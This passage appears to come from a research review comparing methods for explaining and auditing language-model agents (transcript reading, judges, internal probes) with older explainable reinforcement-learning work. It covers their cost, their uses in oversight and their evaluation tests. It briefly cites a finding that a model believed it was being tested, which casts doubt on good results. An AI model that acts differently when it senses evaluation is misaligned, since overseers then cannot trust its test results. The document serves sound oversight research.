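| Decision | Whether to stop an action or look into a plan | Which failure to fix, which model to release | Whether to believe a test result or a stated reason | Which agent to use, when a person should take over |
| Refutation | Change the prompt or the trace | Predict new runs, change the situation | Change the internal activity or the prompt | Predict new actions, change the game |
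| Cost per run | Low to read, very high to resample | One reading by a judge | Tiny for a probe, high for written descriptions | Low for clips, higher for written summaries |
| After further training | Test the traces again | Keep the rubric, collect new runs | Check the tools again and perhaps retrain them | Make the explanation again |
| Weights | Not needed, but the raw trace is | Not needed | Needed | Needed for some saliency maps and for reward decomposition |

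The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Sampling 50 continuations from every turn of a 64-turn software-engineering run generates about as much text as a judge would process by reading that run 1,600 times. A probe adds almost no computation, since it uses internal activity that the model computes anyway. If each written description of that activity takes 100 tokens, describing it at every token would produce 100 times as much text as the run itself, so an auditor has to choose which tokens to examine.

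For decisions that developers face now, the strongest case is for putting most of the effort into reading transcripts, including the traces. This requires few resources, already influences training, and can be done by outsiders without the weights. Part of the case for internal work is that traces may become much less informative. Developers would then need tools that take years to build, so they have to start before the traces fail. How much effort internal work deserves depends on how quickly traces are becoming less informative, and two reports about particular models are a weak basis for estimating that.

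Tools that examine a model's internals can also already be used to check assumptions behind the other approaches. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding about tests is an example, because a developer who learns that a model thought it was being tested has reason to doubt a good result. Work on explaining robots and game agents is harder to rank on this scale because it mostly serves different users.

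### Methods and tests from the older field

A sceptic could argue that research on language-model agents should take almost nothing from explainable reinforcement learning. Explanations are meant to help people build better agents or use them more safely. The field has produced hundreds of papers without showing that its explanations regularly do this, so there is little reason to expect more from them in a harder setting.

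The second premise is largely right. Even Saulières's four needs do not include evidence that explanations lead to better agents. Explanations have exposed real faults in some cases, which is a necessary step towards fixing them. Juozapaitis and colleagues used reward parts to trace training errors, and Delfosse and colleagues found that a Pong agent had learned to ignore the ball. But neither result shows that developers who have such explanations generally build better agents than developers who don't.

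The sceptic's conclusion is reasonable for the older *methods*. Researchers should have to show again that saliency maps and highlights summaries are useful, this time on language-model agents and against simple alternatives such as having a judge read the transcript.

The case against older methods of explaining reinforcement-learning agents does not extend to the tests used to evaluate them. Much of the evidence against saliency maps comes from researchers in the same field, who moved the bricks in Breakout or counted how many people could identify an agent's goal. Those tests successfully showed where explanations failed, so sceptics who cite the failures are already relying on the tests.

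The sceptic can point out that language-model researchers have developed their own tests, including planted hints and edited traces. This leaves research on explaining reinforcement-learning agents with less to add, but it still has something to offer. For instance, Saulières describes a test by Wäldchen and colleagues in which an agent plays Connect Four while seeing only the cells that an explanation method marks as important. The more games the agent wins, the more useful the marked cells must be.

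A developer could do something similar with the rebooking agent by giving a second agent only the passages that an attribution method had marked and checking whether it proposed the same flight. If it did not, the method had probably left out something important. If it did, the passages were enough for the task, but the developer would still have to change them in the first agent's input to learn whether that agent had used them.
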